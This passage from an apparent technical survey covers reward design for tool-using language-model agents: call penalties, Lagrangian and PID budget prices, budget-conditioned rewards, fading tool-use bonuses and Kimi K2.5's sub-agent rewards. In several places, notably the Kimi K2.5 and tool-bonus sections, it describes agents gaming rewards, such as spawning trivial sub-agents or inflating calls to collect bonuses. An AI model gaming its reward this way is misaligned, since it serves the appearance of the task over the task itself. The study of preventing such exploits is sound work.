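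Like OTC's best-known count, LightSearcher's record never rises. Once it is zero, three searches score 0.55 and four score 0.52, so the penalty hardly discourages a fourth search that adds nothing. HDPO and EAPO start over with each group.

Like OTC, HDPO and LightSearcher do not discourage a needless search that every correct rollout makes. EAPO discourages such a search only if one of its tool-free attempts succeeds. With two attempts, a model that can answer from memory half the time will fail both in a quarter of groups.

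The shortest correct rollout also may not be the best one, since an extra call may check an answer that was already right. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for efficient agents, asked people to choose between pairs of rollouts. In the 22 pairs that differed only in the number of tool calls, votes split evenly between the rollout with fewer calls and the one with more. People's preferences were much easier to predict when the number of turns differed.

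### Judging the calls themselves

Like other gated charges, these methods ignore D's wasted calls. *FaithEyes* (2026) found a related problem with a tool-use bonus given only when the answer was correct. The number of calls dropped towards zero during training and never recovered. Scoring how helpful the calls were, independently of the answer, prevented this.

A language model can also judge whether each call was necessary. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 Nano as the judge and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each call it judged unnecessary. They had first taught agents to associate searching with a label that looked like a web source, by adding it to factual questions that the agents learned to answer by searching. When the same label appeared on GSM8K maths problems, the search rate rose from 0.9% to 40.1%. With the judge's penalty in training, the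 rate was 0.2%, and accuracy on the labelled problems was 92.8%, compared with 83.0% without the penalty.

A judge can easily tell that a web search is unnecessary for an arithmetic problem. Deciding whether a fourth search on a factual question is necessary is much harder, particularly because the judge must base its decision on what a competent model would need, not on the knowledge this model has. Mistakes can also have a large effect on the reward. If the judge wrongly marked two of A's three calls as unnecessary, A's reward would fall to 0, the same as C's reward for a wrong guess.

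A model may contain better information about whether it needs a tool than its decisions reflect. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that seven models' perceived need for a tool was only weakly related to whether the tool helped them. Small estimators trained on the models' internal activations predicted need better than the models' own statements did. Sun and colleagues likewise used information already in the models about their need for a tool, and cut calls by 38% with a 1.7% loss of accuracy. Both methods work without retraining the model, but a designer could in principle use such an estimate to set the penalty for each call.

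The most direct way to test whether a tool call was necessary is to run the rest of the rollout with and without its result. *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for visual tools, starting both continuations from the same point in the model's reasoning, and uses the outcome to choose training examples. Luck affects every continuation, so a reliable test needs many pairs and a lot of compute. If a call raises the chance of success from 60% to 80%, a single pair will show the call helping 32% of the time, hurting 12% of the time, and making no difference 56% of the time.

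## Setting a limit instead of a price

When the reward includes a penalty for each call, the designer chooses the size of the penalty and learns only after training how many calls the agent makes. But designers often know in advance how many calls they can allow, because a search provider limits them or a user won't wait for more than a few. They can then set a hard cap, limit the average number of calls, or state a budget in each request to the agent.

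Rollouts A to D show how three kinds of limit differ when each is set at two calls. A hard cap ends any rollout that attempts a third call, so A loses that call and probably its correct answer. A bound on the average applies across many tasks, and the four rollouts satisfy it because they average exactly two calls, even though D made four. A stated budget appears in the prompt and applies only to that request, and the agent has to plan its calls around it. Only B answers correctly within this budget.

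A hard cap on tool calls needs no training. In the student project *Budget-Conditioned Tool Use for Countdown Reasoning*, De Donno trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to solve Countdown puzzles by testing candidate sums in a Python interpreter, then capped the number of calls it could make.

| Cap on calls | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 18.0% | 30.5% | 35.6% | 37.6% | 41.2% |
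| Average calls | 0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.1 |

The first two calls bring most of the gain. But a cap during training did not teach the model to follow a budget. De Donno trained another version with a call budget in the prompt and a cap set to the same number. When a looser cap replaced that cap, the model made an average of about 1.76 calls whether the prompt allowed none or three.

### A price that adjusts itself

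To bound the average, the designer can let the training software find the right price. A problem with a reward to maximise and a cost to keep below a limit is a constrained Markov decision process. If $r$ is the reward for a rollout, $n$ its number of calls and $B$ the limit, the objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[n] \le B$$

The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a penalty by means of a number $\lambda \ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier:

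$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[n] - B)$$

While $\lambda$ stays fixed, $\lambda B$ is a constant that the policy cannot change. Maximising $\mathcal{L}$ is then the same as training on $r - \lambda n$, so the multiplier is simply a price per call. After each batch, the software compares the average number of calls $\bar n$ with the limit and adjusts the price:

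$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\bar n - B)\bigr)$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the price changes. The table shows three updates for a limit of two calls per task, with a step size of 0.05 and a starting price of zero.

| Update | Average calls | Calculation | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 0 + 0.05 × 2.0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 0.10 + 0.05 × 1.0 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.15 − 0.05 × 0.4 | 0.13 |

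After the second update, an extra call increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 15 percentage points. In the third batch, the average falls below two calls, so the price drops. If the agent stays below the limit for long enough, the price reaches zero and the reward depends only on correctness.

The designer can also use the final price to estimate how much accuracy a slightly higher limit would add. *CLAUSE* (2025), which applies the method to agents that search graphs of facts, notes that under standard mathematical conditions the price equals the accuracy gained per unit of extra budget. If the price settles at 0.13, raising the limit from 2 to 2.1 calls per task should increase accuracy by about 1.3 percentage points.

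The simple version can fail. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, used the method to limit the average length of answers to mathematics problems. When every token carried a penalty, answers became extremely short early in training. Their algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, which probably made this worse by amplifying the penalty in groups where every answer was wrong.

Liu and colleagues therefore penalize only the part of an answer above the limit, as with the allowance for tool calls described earlier. With an average limit of 1,500 tokens, the modified version solved 48.3% of test problems using an average of 2,119 tokens, while the simple version solved 47.4% using 3,281. The simple version did recover from its collapse, unlike the Lagrangian runs with a brevity reward described earlier.

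They also cap the penalty for exceeding the limit so that a correct answer never scores below a wrong one that stays within it. With a limit of two calls and a maximum of ten, the cap would be 0.25 for every two calls over the limit. A capped penalty may be too small to enforce the limit, so the designer has to decide whether correct answers or the limit should take priority.

### Why the price oscillates

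The price reflects every past excess, and the agent takes time to respond to a change in price. In the second update above, the agent was already making fewer calls, but the price rose because the average was still above two. The price keeps rising until calls fall to the limit. By then it is too high, so calls drop below the limit. The price then falls, and it is too low by the time calls return to the limit.

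A PID controller (short for proportional, integral and derivative) can damp this cycle by also taking account of how the excess is changing. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, used one at the delivery company Meituan to train an agent whose budget is money, not tool calls. The agent handles complaints about food orders from simulated customers, and it should issue a voucher in fewer than 30% of conversations. If $e_k$ is the amount by which the voucher rate exceeds the target at step $k$, the update is

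$$\lambda_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}\Bigl(\lambda_k + K_P\, e_k + K_I \sum_{j \le k} e_j + K_D\,(e_k - e_{k-1}),\; 0,\; \lambda_{\max}\Bigr)$$

The $K_P$ term is the ordinary update. The $K_I$ term responds to the total excess since training began, and the $K_D$ term responds to the latest change in the excess. Suppose the designer of the tool-calling agent sets $K_P$ and $K_D$ to 0.05 and $K_I$ to zero. The second update then adds 0.05 because the agent is one call over the limit and subtracts 0.05 because the excess has fallen by one, so the price stays at 0.10 instead of rising to 0.15.

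Without a price, a 7-billion-parameter agent issued vouchers in 38.8% of conversations. The rate oscillated and ended at 34.5% under the ordinary update, and it was 30.8% with the PID controller. A fixed price lowered the rate to 24.6%, but customer satisfaction was 2.52 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.74 with the PID controller.

These differences are small for a test with 80 simulated customers. The gap between 34.5% and 30.8% is about three conversations, although Gao and colleagues averaged three runs of the test. A lower fixed price might also have brought the rate close to 30%. The controller did not remove every swing in the voucher rate. With a stricter target of 20%, the rate climbed again around step 60, and the controller had to raise the price sharply a second time to bring it down.

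The ordinary update may be enough if the steps are small. In *LACONIC*, step sizes from 0.001 to 0.01 gave similar control over length, though the run with the largest step also had a lower cap on the penalty weight.

### What an average allows

An agent that makes one call on each of nine tasks and eleven on the tenth averages two calls per task. It meets an average limit of two, but the tenth task may cost more than its user will pay or hit a provider's limit. The same thing happened with answer length in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The table shows the average number of tokens per answer on four mathematics benchmarks.

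| Limit on the training average | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3,976 | 2,448 | 1,869 | 1,556 |
| 1,000 | 2,665 | 1,669 | 1,189 | 1,049 |

On AIME, the hardest of the four, answers were two to nearly three times as long as the limit. Part of the overrun comes from allowing up to 32,000 tokens per answer in testing, compared with about 4,000 in training. Liu and colleagues also chose to limit the average length so that answers to hard problems could exceed it. An average limit suits a company with a fixed total budget, but not a user who needs every answer to stay within the limit.

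Averaging also causes a problem when requests have different budgets. If half the requests allow two calls and half allow ten, an agent that always makes six calls meets the average budget of six but exceeds the limit on every two-call request. Avoiding this requires a separate constraint for each budget.

### Ten rewards for keeping to a stated budget

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) compare ways of training an agent to follow whatever budget the prompt states. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where an agent writes Python code to carry out requests in simulated apps, and on BabyAI, a grid world described in text. The budgets limited turns, API calls (requests to an app) or generated tokens in AppWorld, and turns in BabyAI. They trained a separate agent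 for each combination of model, environment and resource, and each agent had to handle all the budgets for its resource.

The agent sees its total budget in the prompt and the amount left in a message after every turn. Each group of eight rollouts shares one task and one budget. For AppWorld, Lamb and colleagues chose six training budgets, ranging from the 1st to the 90th percentile of usage by an agent trained on success alone. For the larger model, the API-call budgets were 10, 15, 18, 22, 26 and 29.

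The rewards depend on success $R$, which is 1 or 0, and on $c$, the amount used divided by the budget. In the table, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, $(c-1)_+$ is the excess over the budget as a fraction of the budget, and $m$ is half of that fraction, up to a maximum of 0.5. The last four columns show each reward for rollouts A to D with a budget of two calls.

| Name | Reward | A | B | C | D |
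|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trunc | $R$, ending the rollout at the budget | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate | $R$ within budget, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | $R$ within budget, otherwise −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Linear-Cost | $R - \min(1, c/2)$ | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | −1 |
| Sigmoid | $R - \sigma(2(c-1))$ | 0.27 | 0.73 | −0.12 | −0.88 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | $R + 1 - 2\sigma(2(c-1)_+)$ | 0.54 | 1 | 0 | −0.76 |
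| Linear-Mag | $R - m$ | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Exp-Mag | $R\,e^{-2(c-1)_+}$ | 0.37 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rate | $R$, minus a learned price if over budget | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Dual | $R - m$, minus a learned price if over budget | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The Rate row uses a price of 1 and the Dual row a price of 0.5, the highest each method allows. Some of the other rewards come from large commercial models. Lamb and colleagues credit Gate-Neg to Kimi K3 and Linear-Cost to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Gate-Neg is the only reward that ranks C's wrong guess above A's correct answer.

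Rate and Dual also use the Lagrangian method, but they limit how often the agent exceeds its budget instead of its average number of tool calls. At most 5% of rollouts at each budget should go over. Each budget has its own price, which rises when the share going over is above 5% and falls when it is below. For the 9-billion-parameter model, if 65% of the rollouts with a budget of ten go over, the price for that budget rises by 0.06 × (0.65 − 0.05) = 0.036. Both methods cap the price so that a success over budget never scores below a failure within budget. Because of these caps, neither method can guarantee the 5% limit.

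If every rollout in a group exceeds the budget, Rate subtracts the same penalty from all of them, and this penalty cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean. Dual fixes this by also penalising the size of the excess. Suppose four rollouts all fail with a budget of two, after 3, 3, 4 and 4 calls. Rate gives each an advantage of zero, while Dual gives +0.125 to the rollouts with 3 calls and −0.125 to those with 4. Groups like this are common at tight budgets early in training. The algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation, so these differences stay small.

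### Which rewards worked

The main measure is the share of tasks that the agent completes within budget. The table averages the results over eight settings (two model sizes with four kinds of budget each). The first column shows how often each reward gave the best result at a given budget, the second shows how often it came within two percentage points of the best, and the third shows its average shortfall from the best in percentage points.

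| Reward | Best | Near best | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | 10.8% | 38.8% | 2.92 |
| Gate | 12.4% | 39.8% | 3.33 |
| Linear-Cost | 11.6% | 39.3% | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 20.1% | 36.9% | 3.82 |
| Sigmoid | 14.0% | 39.2% | 4.31 |
| Exp-Mag | 7.8% | 22.9% | 4.32 |
| Gate-Neg | 16.1% | 26.0% | 6.00 |
| Rate | 3.1% | 26.0% | 7.46 |
| Trunc | 6.6% | 20.5% | 7.56 |
| Linear-Mag | 3.1% | 6.5% | 14.01 |

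The order of the top few rewards means little because most results come from a single training run. When Lamb and colleagues repeated one of the Linear-Mag runs twice, success at intermediate budgets differed by around ten points between runs. It is more informative that Gate performs about as well as Dual, because Gate has no price to learn or penalty to tune.

Gate works here even though it has the same form as the minimum rule that collapsed with the 200-token brevity reward. Hardly any answers could earn that reward at the start of training, whereas many rollouts can meet the budgets here because they are based on what a trained agent actually uses. With a budget far below normal use, Gate might collapse too.

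Gate also did better than Trunc, although both give A to D the same rewards. Under Gate, a rollout that exceeds the budget continues. If another rollout in the group succeeds within budget, the update discourages the actions the first rollout took after its budget ran out. Trunc never produces those actions, so the agent gets no training on what to do after the budget runs out. Trunc does save the compute that the extra steps would have used.

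The second measure is compliance, the share of rollouts that end within budget when no hard cap is enforced. Agents trained with Gate-Neg generally had the highest compliance but completed fewer tasks than those trained with Gate, perhaps because they hesitated near the limit. None of the rewards produced perfect compliance, so a strict limit still needs a hard cap.

Stating a budget without training on it did little. With a generous budget of 36 turns, the untrained models completed only 37% and 19% of AppWorld tasks within it. Training on success alone helped, but the stronger budget rewards did better on both measures. They kept most of that lead on harder AppWorld tasks with unfamiliar apps and on ASTRA-bench (unrelated to the ASTRA reward described earlier), a set of personal-assistant tasks that the agents had not trained on.

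The results are less encouraging for tool calls. Agents with turn or token budgets generally used more turns or tokens when the prompt allowed more. Agents with API-call budgets made many more calls on harder tasks, but the number of calls changed comparatively little with the stated budget. A turn budget can leave the number of calls unchanged, because an agent can put several calls into one turn. Three of the trained agents, whose prompt advised them to combine calls, made about 1.9 API calls per turn with a budget of 10 turns, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32.

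### Spending everything or stopping early

A budget stated in the prompt is more flexible than a fixed penalty because the same model can make few tool calls for one user and many for another. A penalty trains a single trade-off between tool use and accuracy into the model, and changing that trade-off means training again.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Any Budget*, trained search agents in this way with budgets of one to five searches. Early in training, a message showed the remaining budget on every turn. Later, the prompt gave only the total, as it would in use. On Bamboogle, their agent based on Qwen2.5-7B answered about 38% of questions correctly with a budget of three, 40% with five and 42% with eight, which was more than it was trained with. The gain from five to eight is only two or three questions, but accuracy also rose with the budget on the other two benchmarks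 they plotted.

The first risk is that the agent treats the budget as a target and spends all of it. Gate and Dual do nothing to prevent this, since they charge nothing for calls within the budget. Sun and colleagues add a reward for saving searches. For a correct answer with $n$ searches out of a budget of $B$, it is

$$R_{\text{tool}} = \frac{B - n}{B}\left(1 - \frac{n - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min} + \xi}\right)$$

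where $n_{\min}$ and $n_{\max}$ are the fewest and most searches among the group's correct rollouts and $\xi$ is a small constant. Wrong answers get nothing. With a budget of five, B earns 0.8 and A earns almost nothing, because it used the most searches of any correct rollout. The weight of this reward grows with the share of correct answers in the group, so the pressure to save is weaker on hard questions.

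Their agents did not use up the budget. The accuracy and productivity they report for Qwen3-4B on 2Wiki imply about 1.1 searches per question out of an allowed five, compared with 1.5 for a version without the saving reward, which was also less accurate (34.8% compared with 37.5%).

De Donno observed an agent using nearly all the calls it was allowed, but it had learned to do this from training examples in which a model made exactly as many calls as the prompt allowed. After imitating them, the agent made an average of 1.00, 1.89 and 2.67 calls with budgets of one, two and three. Many of the examples ended with a guess once the budget ran out. With a budget of one call, the agent solved 9.8% of the puzzles, fewer than the 21.2% it solved with none.

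Reinforcement learning had the opposite effect in the same project. The reward subtracted 0.8 for every call over the budget, and the agent stopped calling the interpreter altogether, even when the prompt allowed three free calls. The size of the penalty probably explains much of this. Before training, the agent averaged 3.3 calls while budgets averaged 1.5, so its penalties would average at least 1.4 per puzzle, more than the reward of 1 for a correct answer. The model was also much smaller than those of Lamb and colleagues, and an equally trained version without tools solved about as many puzzles, so the agent had little to lose by giving up the interpreter.

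The other risk is that the agent stops early and guesses to save its budget. Sun and colleagues checked for this by comparing their Qwen3-4B agent with a version trained without the saving reward, on 2Wiki with a budget of five searches. Their agent was wrong on 77 questions that the other version got right, and in 41 of those cases, 0.33% of the test set, it still had searches left. It was right on 417 questions that the other version got wrong. The agent did sometimes stop early, but it rarely lost a correct answer by doing so. The count of 41 leaves out correct guesses, which the saving reward would have reinforced.

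## Paying agents to use tools, and withdrawing the payment

De Donno's agent stopped using its interpreter because of a harsh penalty, but agents can also stop using tools when calls carry no penalty. In *ParaVT* (2026), an agent that answers questions about videos went from 2.5 tool calls per rollout to none within seven steps of GRPO training.

One reason models may stop calling a tool is that they can do worse with it than without it until they learn to use it. Fang and Sun's model, for example, answered 17.3% of arithmetic problems correctly with tools and 61.9% without. Early in training, a reward for correctness alone therefore favours avoiding the tool. If the model stops calling the tool before it gets better at using it, it never learns what the tool can do.

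A bonus for tool calls can get the model through this period, but it has to be large. If a correct answer earns 1, a bonus for every rollout that uses the tool must exceed 0.45 to make up for that model's lower accuracy. If only correct answers qualify, the bonus must exceed 2.58, because the model would receive it on only 17.3% of the problems. This restriction therefore weakens the bonus most when accuracy is lowest, which is also when the bonus is most needed.

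Tool use can increase during reinforcement learning instead of collapsing. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) first trained a model on examples of tool use. Reinforcement learning then raised the model's average number of working calls per rollout from below one to about one, and its accuracy on Countdown puzzles improved.

### Accuracy rises while tool use vanishes

In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) trained Mini-o3, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to zoom in on parts of an image, on 1,200 questions about the positions of objects in three-dimensional scenes. The table gives accuracy on 3DSRBench, a benchmark of 5,250 similar questions, and the share of training rollouts with at least one tool call. Mini-o3 scored 54.5% on the benchmark before this training.

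| Training | Accuracy | Tool use at start | Tool use at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 59.2% | 20% | 2% |
| Tools banned | 58.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Bonus for tool use | 59.9% | 20% | 100% |
| Entropy term | 62.9% | 20% | 3% |
| Tools banned, entropy term | 57.8% | 0% | 0% |

The bonus went only to correct answers in rollouts with at least one tool call. Such a bonus $b$ works like a multiplier of $1 + b$, so with $b = 0.2$, calling a tool increases the expected reward even if it lowers the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 51%. The training algorithm also skips groups of rollouts whose rewards are all equal, which would normally include groups where every answer is correct. If only some rollouts in such a group made a call, the bonus makes their rewards differ, and the group then trains the agent to call tools.

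Kim and colleagues also tried a bonus that shrinks to zero as the share of rollouts using the tool reaches a target. Tool use still rose to nearly 100% within 20 steps.

The extra calls added little new evidence. Partway through training, the agent with the bonus cropped about three times as often as the one trained on correctness alone, but its crops for a given question overlapped about as much (0.557 against 0.554, where 1 means identical).

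The entropy term encourages variety directly by rewarding the model for spreading probability over more possible next tokens. Its weight is 0.03 times the shortfall from a target entropy of 0.9, and zero when entropy is above the target. With this term, the overlap fell to 0.494 and accuracy was highest, although the agent had almost stopped calling tools by the end.

Kim and colleagues compare tools to scaffolding. They suggest that early calls expose the model to evidence that improves its reasoning, and that the improvement remains after the calls stop. The best support comes from the entropy runs, where the entropy term raised accuracy by 3.7 points with tools and lowered it by 0.3 without them. Using the term for only the first 60 steps still gave 62.5% accuracy.

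The effect of banning tools is much less certain. The gap of 1.1 points is small, and each figure seems to come from a single training run. The agent trained on correctness alone still made calls in about 2% of rollouts, and those calls could account for the whole gap if enough of them corrected a wrong answer. A more direct test would allow tools early in training, then ban them for the rest of training and during evaluation.

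The collapse is easier to reproduce. On a larger set of 6,000 spatial questions, tool use fell from about 40% to near zero. On questions about medical images, with a different agent and a wider range of tools, accuracy was 46.3% when the reward was for correctness alone, 47.2% with the bonus and 48.8% with the entropy term. Those scores are consistent with a test of 451 questions, so compared with rewarding correctness alone, the bonus added four correct answers and the entropy term added eleven.

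Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, found no lasting benefit from practice with a zoom tool. They trained two models on about 15,000 questions, mostly about high-resolution images, once with the tool and once without it. Tested without the tool, Qwen2.5-VL scored 63.6% after training with it and 64.4% after training without it. Qwen3-VL scored 68.1% and 67.8%, respectively. The two studies can both be right, since finding small details may teach a model less than working out spatial relations does, but practice with a tool evidently does not always improve a model's performance without it.

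Ma and colleagues also inspected questions that the trained Qwen2.5-VL still got wrong both with and without the tool. They judged that the model should have zoomed in for 82 of the 100 questions where it had not called the tool. Of the 99 where it had, it cropped the wrong region in 52, and in 37 it cropped the right region but still answered wrongly. A bonus for calling the tool addresses only the missing calls. When Ma and colleagues tried one, it mainly changed how often the models called the tool and did not produce sustained progress on the hard questions.

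### A capped bonus that fades

Qin, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins*, use a bonus that does not depend on the answer and withdraw it during training. Their method, SPEAR, has the reward

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \mu \cdot \min(1,\; 0.1\,n) + R_{\text{format}}$$

where $R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, $n$ is the number of turns with a valid tool call, and correct formatting adds 0.1. The factor $\mu$ starts at 1.

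Excluding the format reward, rollouts A to D initially earn 1.3, 1.1, −1 and −0.6. The bonus ranks A above B because A made more calls, whereas a tool-call penalty would do the opposite.

Within a group, a wrong answer can never outscore a correct one with the same formatting. Ten or more calls raise a wrong answer to 0, while a correct answer without calls earns 1. On average, however, the bonus for calls can outweigh a loss of accuracy. A correct answer earns 2 more than a wrong one, so each call, up to the tenth, offsets a drop of 5 percentage points in the chance of success. An agent that is right 90% of the time without tools earns 0.8 on average. If it makes ten calls and is right only 45% of the time, it earns −0.1 + 1 = 0.9.

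The factor $\mu$ falls along a cosine curve over the first 200 steps:

$$\mu = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{200}\right)$$

After step 200, the reward for tool calls stays at zero. The last row of the table shows how large a drop in the chance of success the reward for ten calls can offset.

| Training step $t$ | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu$ | 1 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0 |
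| Drop offset, in percentage points | 50 | 43 | 25 | 7 | 0 |

The schedule is fixed in advance, unlike the weights that He and colleagues recalculate as the model learns. The bonus does fade, because Qin and colleagues do not divide by the group's standard deviation. That division would amplify even a very small bonus.

One experiment compared no bonus, a constant bonus and a fading bonus for tool use on mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5-32B with a code interpreter. Without a bonus, the model often wrote code that failed because of missing imports or undefined variables, and it soon went back to reasoning in text. With a constant bonus, the model learned to call the interpreter, but later made so many calls that it ran out of context before answering, and accuracy fell. The fading bonus avoided both problems.

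SPEAR also trains the model again on its own past successes, so the fairest test of the bonus compares the full method with a version that has only this replay. On two years of the AIME competition, with two models and two context limits, the bonus raised accuracy in all eight comparisons, by 0.5 to 5.0 points. On ALFWorld's household tasks, with GRPO, it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 77.3% to 88.9% but lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's from 90.6% to 85.2%.

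The models kept calling tools after the bonus ended. The mathematics runs lasted 300 steps, so the last 100 had no bonus. With the longer context limit, Qwen2.5-32B still averaged 7.1 turns with tool calls per problem, and Qwen3-32B averaged 4.4.

Excess calls may also persist after the bonus is withdrawn, because nothing in the reward then discourages them. On factual questions, a 7-billion-parameter search agent trained with SPEAR made about 14.5 calls per question, while agents of the same size that Wang and colleagues trained without a penalty for calls made 1.7 to 3.3 on Natural Questions. The SPEAR agent was more accurate than Search-R1 on the multi-step questions of HotpotQA (46.9% versus 37.0%) but less accurate on Natural Questions (35.7% versus 39.3%).

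### Learning the tool before the task

A bonus for each tool call rewards clumsy and skilful calls equally. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026) instead reward skilful calls for the first 200 training steps. The agent earns points for enlarging the region that a question refers to, turning a rotated page the right way up, or drawing a line at the right place on a chart. For the next 200 steps, they reward only the answer and the format.

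The score for enlarging a region compares the agent's crop with the target:

$$\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + 0.1\,FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the area of the target inside the crop, $FP$ is the area of the crop outside the target, and $FN$ is the area of the target that the crop misses. A crop that contains the whole target but is ten times as large scores 0.69, about the same as one that shows exactly half the target. When Dong and colleagues raised the weight on $FP$ from 0.1 to 1, calls fell from 3.20 to 2.13 per question on VisualProbe, a visual search benchmark, and accuracy fell from 46.3% to 42.9%.

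Half of the first-stage tool reward depends on the best tool result anywhere in the rollout, so a bad crop doesn't reduce it and the agent can explore. The other half depends on the image the agent names in its answer, so the agent also has to recognise which crop worked.

The table compares ways of training Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The first two columns show scores on documents, which are often rotated or flipped, and on infographics at reduced resolution. The other columns show accuracy on VisualProbe and on scientific charts.

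| Reward | Rotated documents | Small infographics | VisualProbe | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50.2 | 50.9 | 28.4 | 41.2 |
| Answer only | 62.6 | 60.2 | 41.9 | 42.0 |
| Answer plus tool-use bonus | 71.1 | 62.5 | 44.1 | 43.0 |
| Answer and tool skill together | 58.1 | 55.7 | 41.4 | 41.6 |
| Tool skill first, then answer | 77.3 | 71.0 | 46.5 | 43.5 |

On all four tests, rewarding skill and answers together did worse than rewarding answers alone, and rewarding them one after the other did best. Some of that advantage may come from longer training, if the single-stage runs lasted only 200 steps.

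The agent kept using tools after the skill reward stopped, typically calling them more often as the second stage went on. It averaged 3.4 calls per question during training. The bonus also encouraged frequent calls, but the agent often answered before making them.

### Rewarding sub-agents in Kimi K2.5

Moonshot AI applies the same idea to delegation in Kimi K2.5, the model on which Cursor built Composer 2. A controller can divide a task among sub-agents, which are copies of an earlier version of the model that work at the same time. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), gives the controller's reward as

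$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

- **Starting sub-agents ($r_{\text{parallel}}$):** This term counters what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the controller does all the work itself. The controller has little reason to try delegating, because it gets feedback only after the sub-agents finish, and even a good plan fails if they make mistakes.
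- **Finishing sub-tasks ($r_{\text{finish}}$):** With only the first bonus, the controller can start large numbers of sub-agents without dividing the task in any meaningful way. Starting one is a single action that always succeeds, whereas finding a useful division is hard. The second term rewards the share of sub-tasks that the sub-agents complete.
- **The result ($r_{\text{perf}}$):** This primary reward measures how well the controller solves the whole task.

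The second bonus makes the first harder to exploit, but a controller could still earn both by handing out many trivial sub-tasks for its sub-agents to complete. Moonshot therefore reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, so that only the result counts at the end. Its description of the reward doesn't give their starting values or the schedule. As in SPEAR, the algorithm does not divide by the group's standard deviation, so the bonuses' influence shrinks with their weights.

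Training updates only the controller. If the sub-agents learned too, a failed task would not show whether the controller had divided it badly or a sub-agent had done its part badly.

Moonshot also limits the length of a rollout in a way that favours useful delegation. It counts critical steps, which include only the longest branch of each parallel group:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Bigl( S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)} \Bigr)$$

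In stage $t$, the controller takes $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ steps, usually one, and sub-agent $i$ takes $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$. The table applies this to a task that needs 60 steps of searching, assuming the controller uses one step to start a group.

| Plan | Critical steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 60 | 60 |
| Three sub-agents with 20 steps each | 21 | 61 |
| Three sub-agents with 50, 5 and 5 steps | 51 | 61 |
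| Three with 20 steps each, plus ten pointless ones with 20 each | 21 | 261 |

With a limit of 30 critical steps, only the second and fourth plans can finish. An uneven split saves little time, and ten extra sub-agents save none. The measure therefore removes the benefit of useless splitting, but it doesn't penalize the wasted compute, because pointless sub-agents add no critical steps unless one runs longer than the longest useful branch.

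Moonshot also wrote training tasks that are hard to complete one step at a time within the limits, such as searching many independent sources. The prompts do not tell the controller to delegate. Delegating makes success on these tasks more likely, so the primary reward favours it even after the bonuses end. Both accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose during training.

On WideSearch, a benchmark for collecting many pieces of information, the system with sub-agents reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and the speedup was largest at the highest target score. Kimi's announcement of the model gives the same range for the reduction in critical steps and reports a reduction in elapsed time of up to 4.5 times.

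The final scores also improved, from 72.7% to 79.0% on WideSearch and from 60.6% to 78.4% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web research. Much of the BrowseComp gain may come from keeping each agent's context short, because a single agent that discarded old context scored 74.9%. These comparisons measure what sub-agents add when the system is used. Measuring what the two bonuses contributed would require a comparison with a controller trained without them.

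### A bonus for tools that turn out to help

All these bonuses require the designer to decide in advance which behaviour to encourage. Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Programming Vision*, let the agent discover some useful tools itself. Their agent, CodeVision, edits images by writing code, so it can use operations that no one listed beforehand, such as increasing the contrast.

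Part of the reward is for using tools that the training data marks as required. The agent earns credit for a required rotation or flip only the first time it performs the operation correctly. For a crop, it earns credit only for improving on its best overlap with the target so far. These improvements add up to the best overlap it reaches, so repeating a crop earns nothing.

For optional tools, the software compares eight rollouts of the same question. If those with an optional tool succeed more often, and at most one rollout without such a tool succeeds, it computes

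$$r_{\text{nec}} = \text{accuracy with the tool} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

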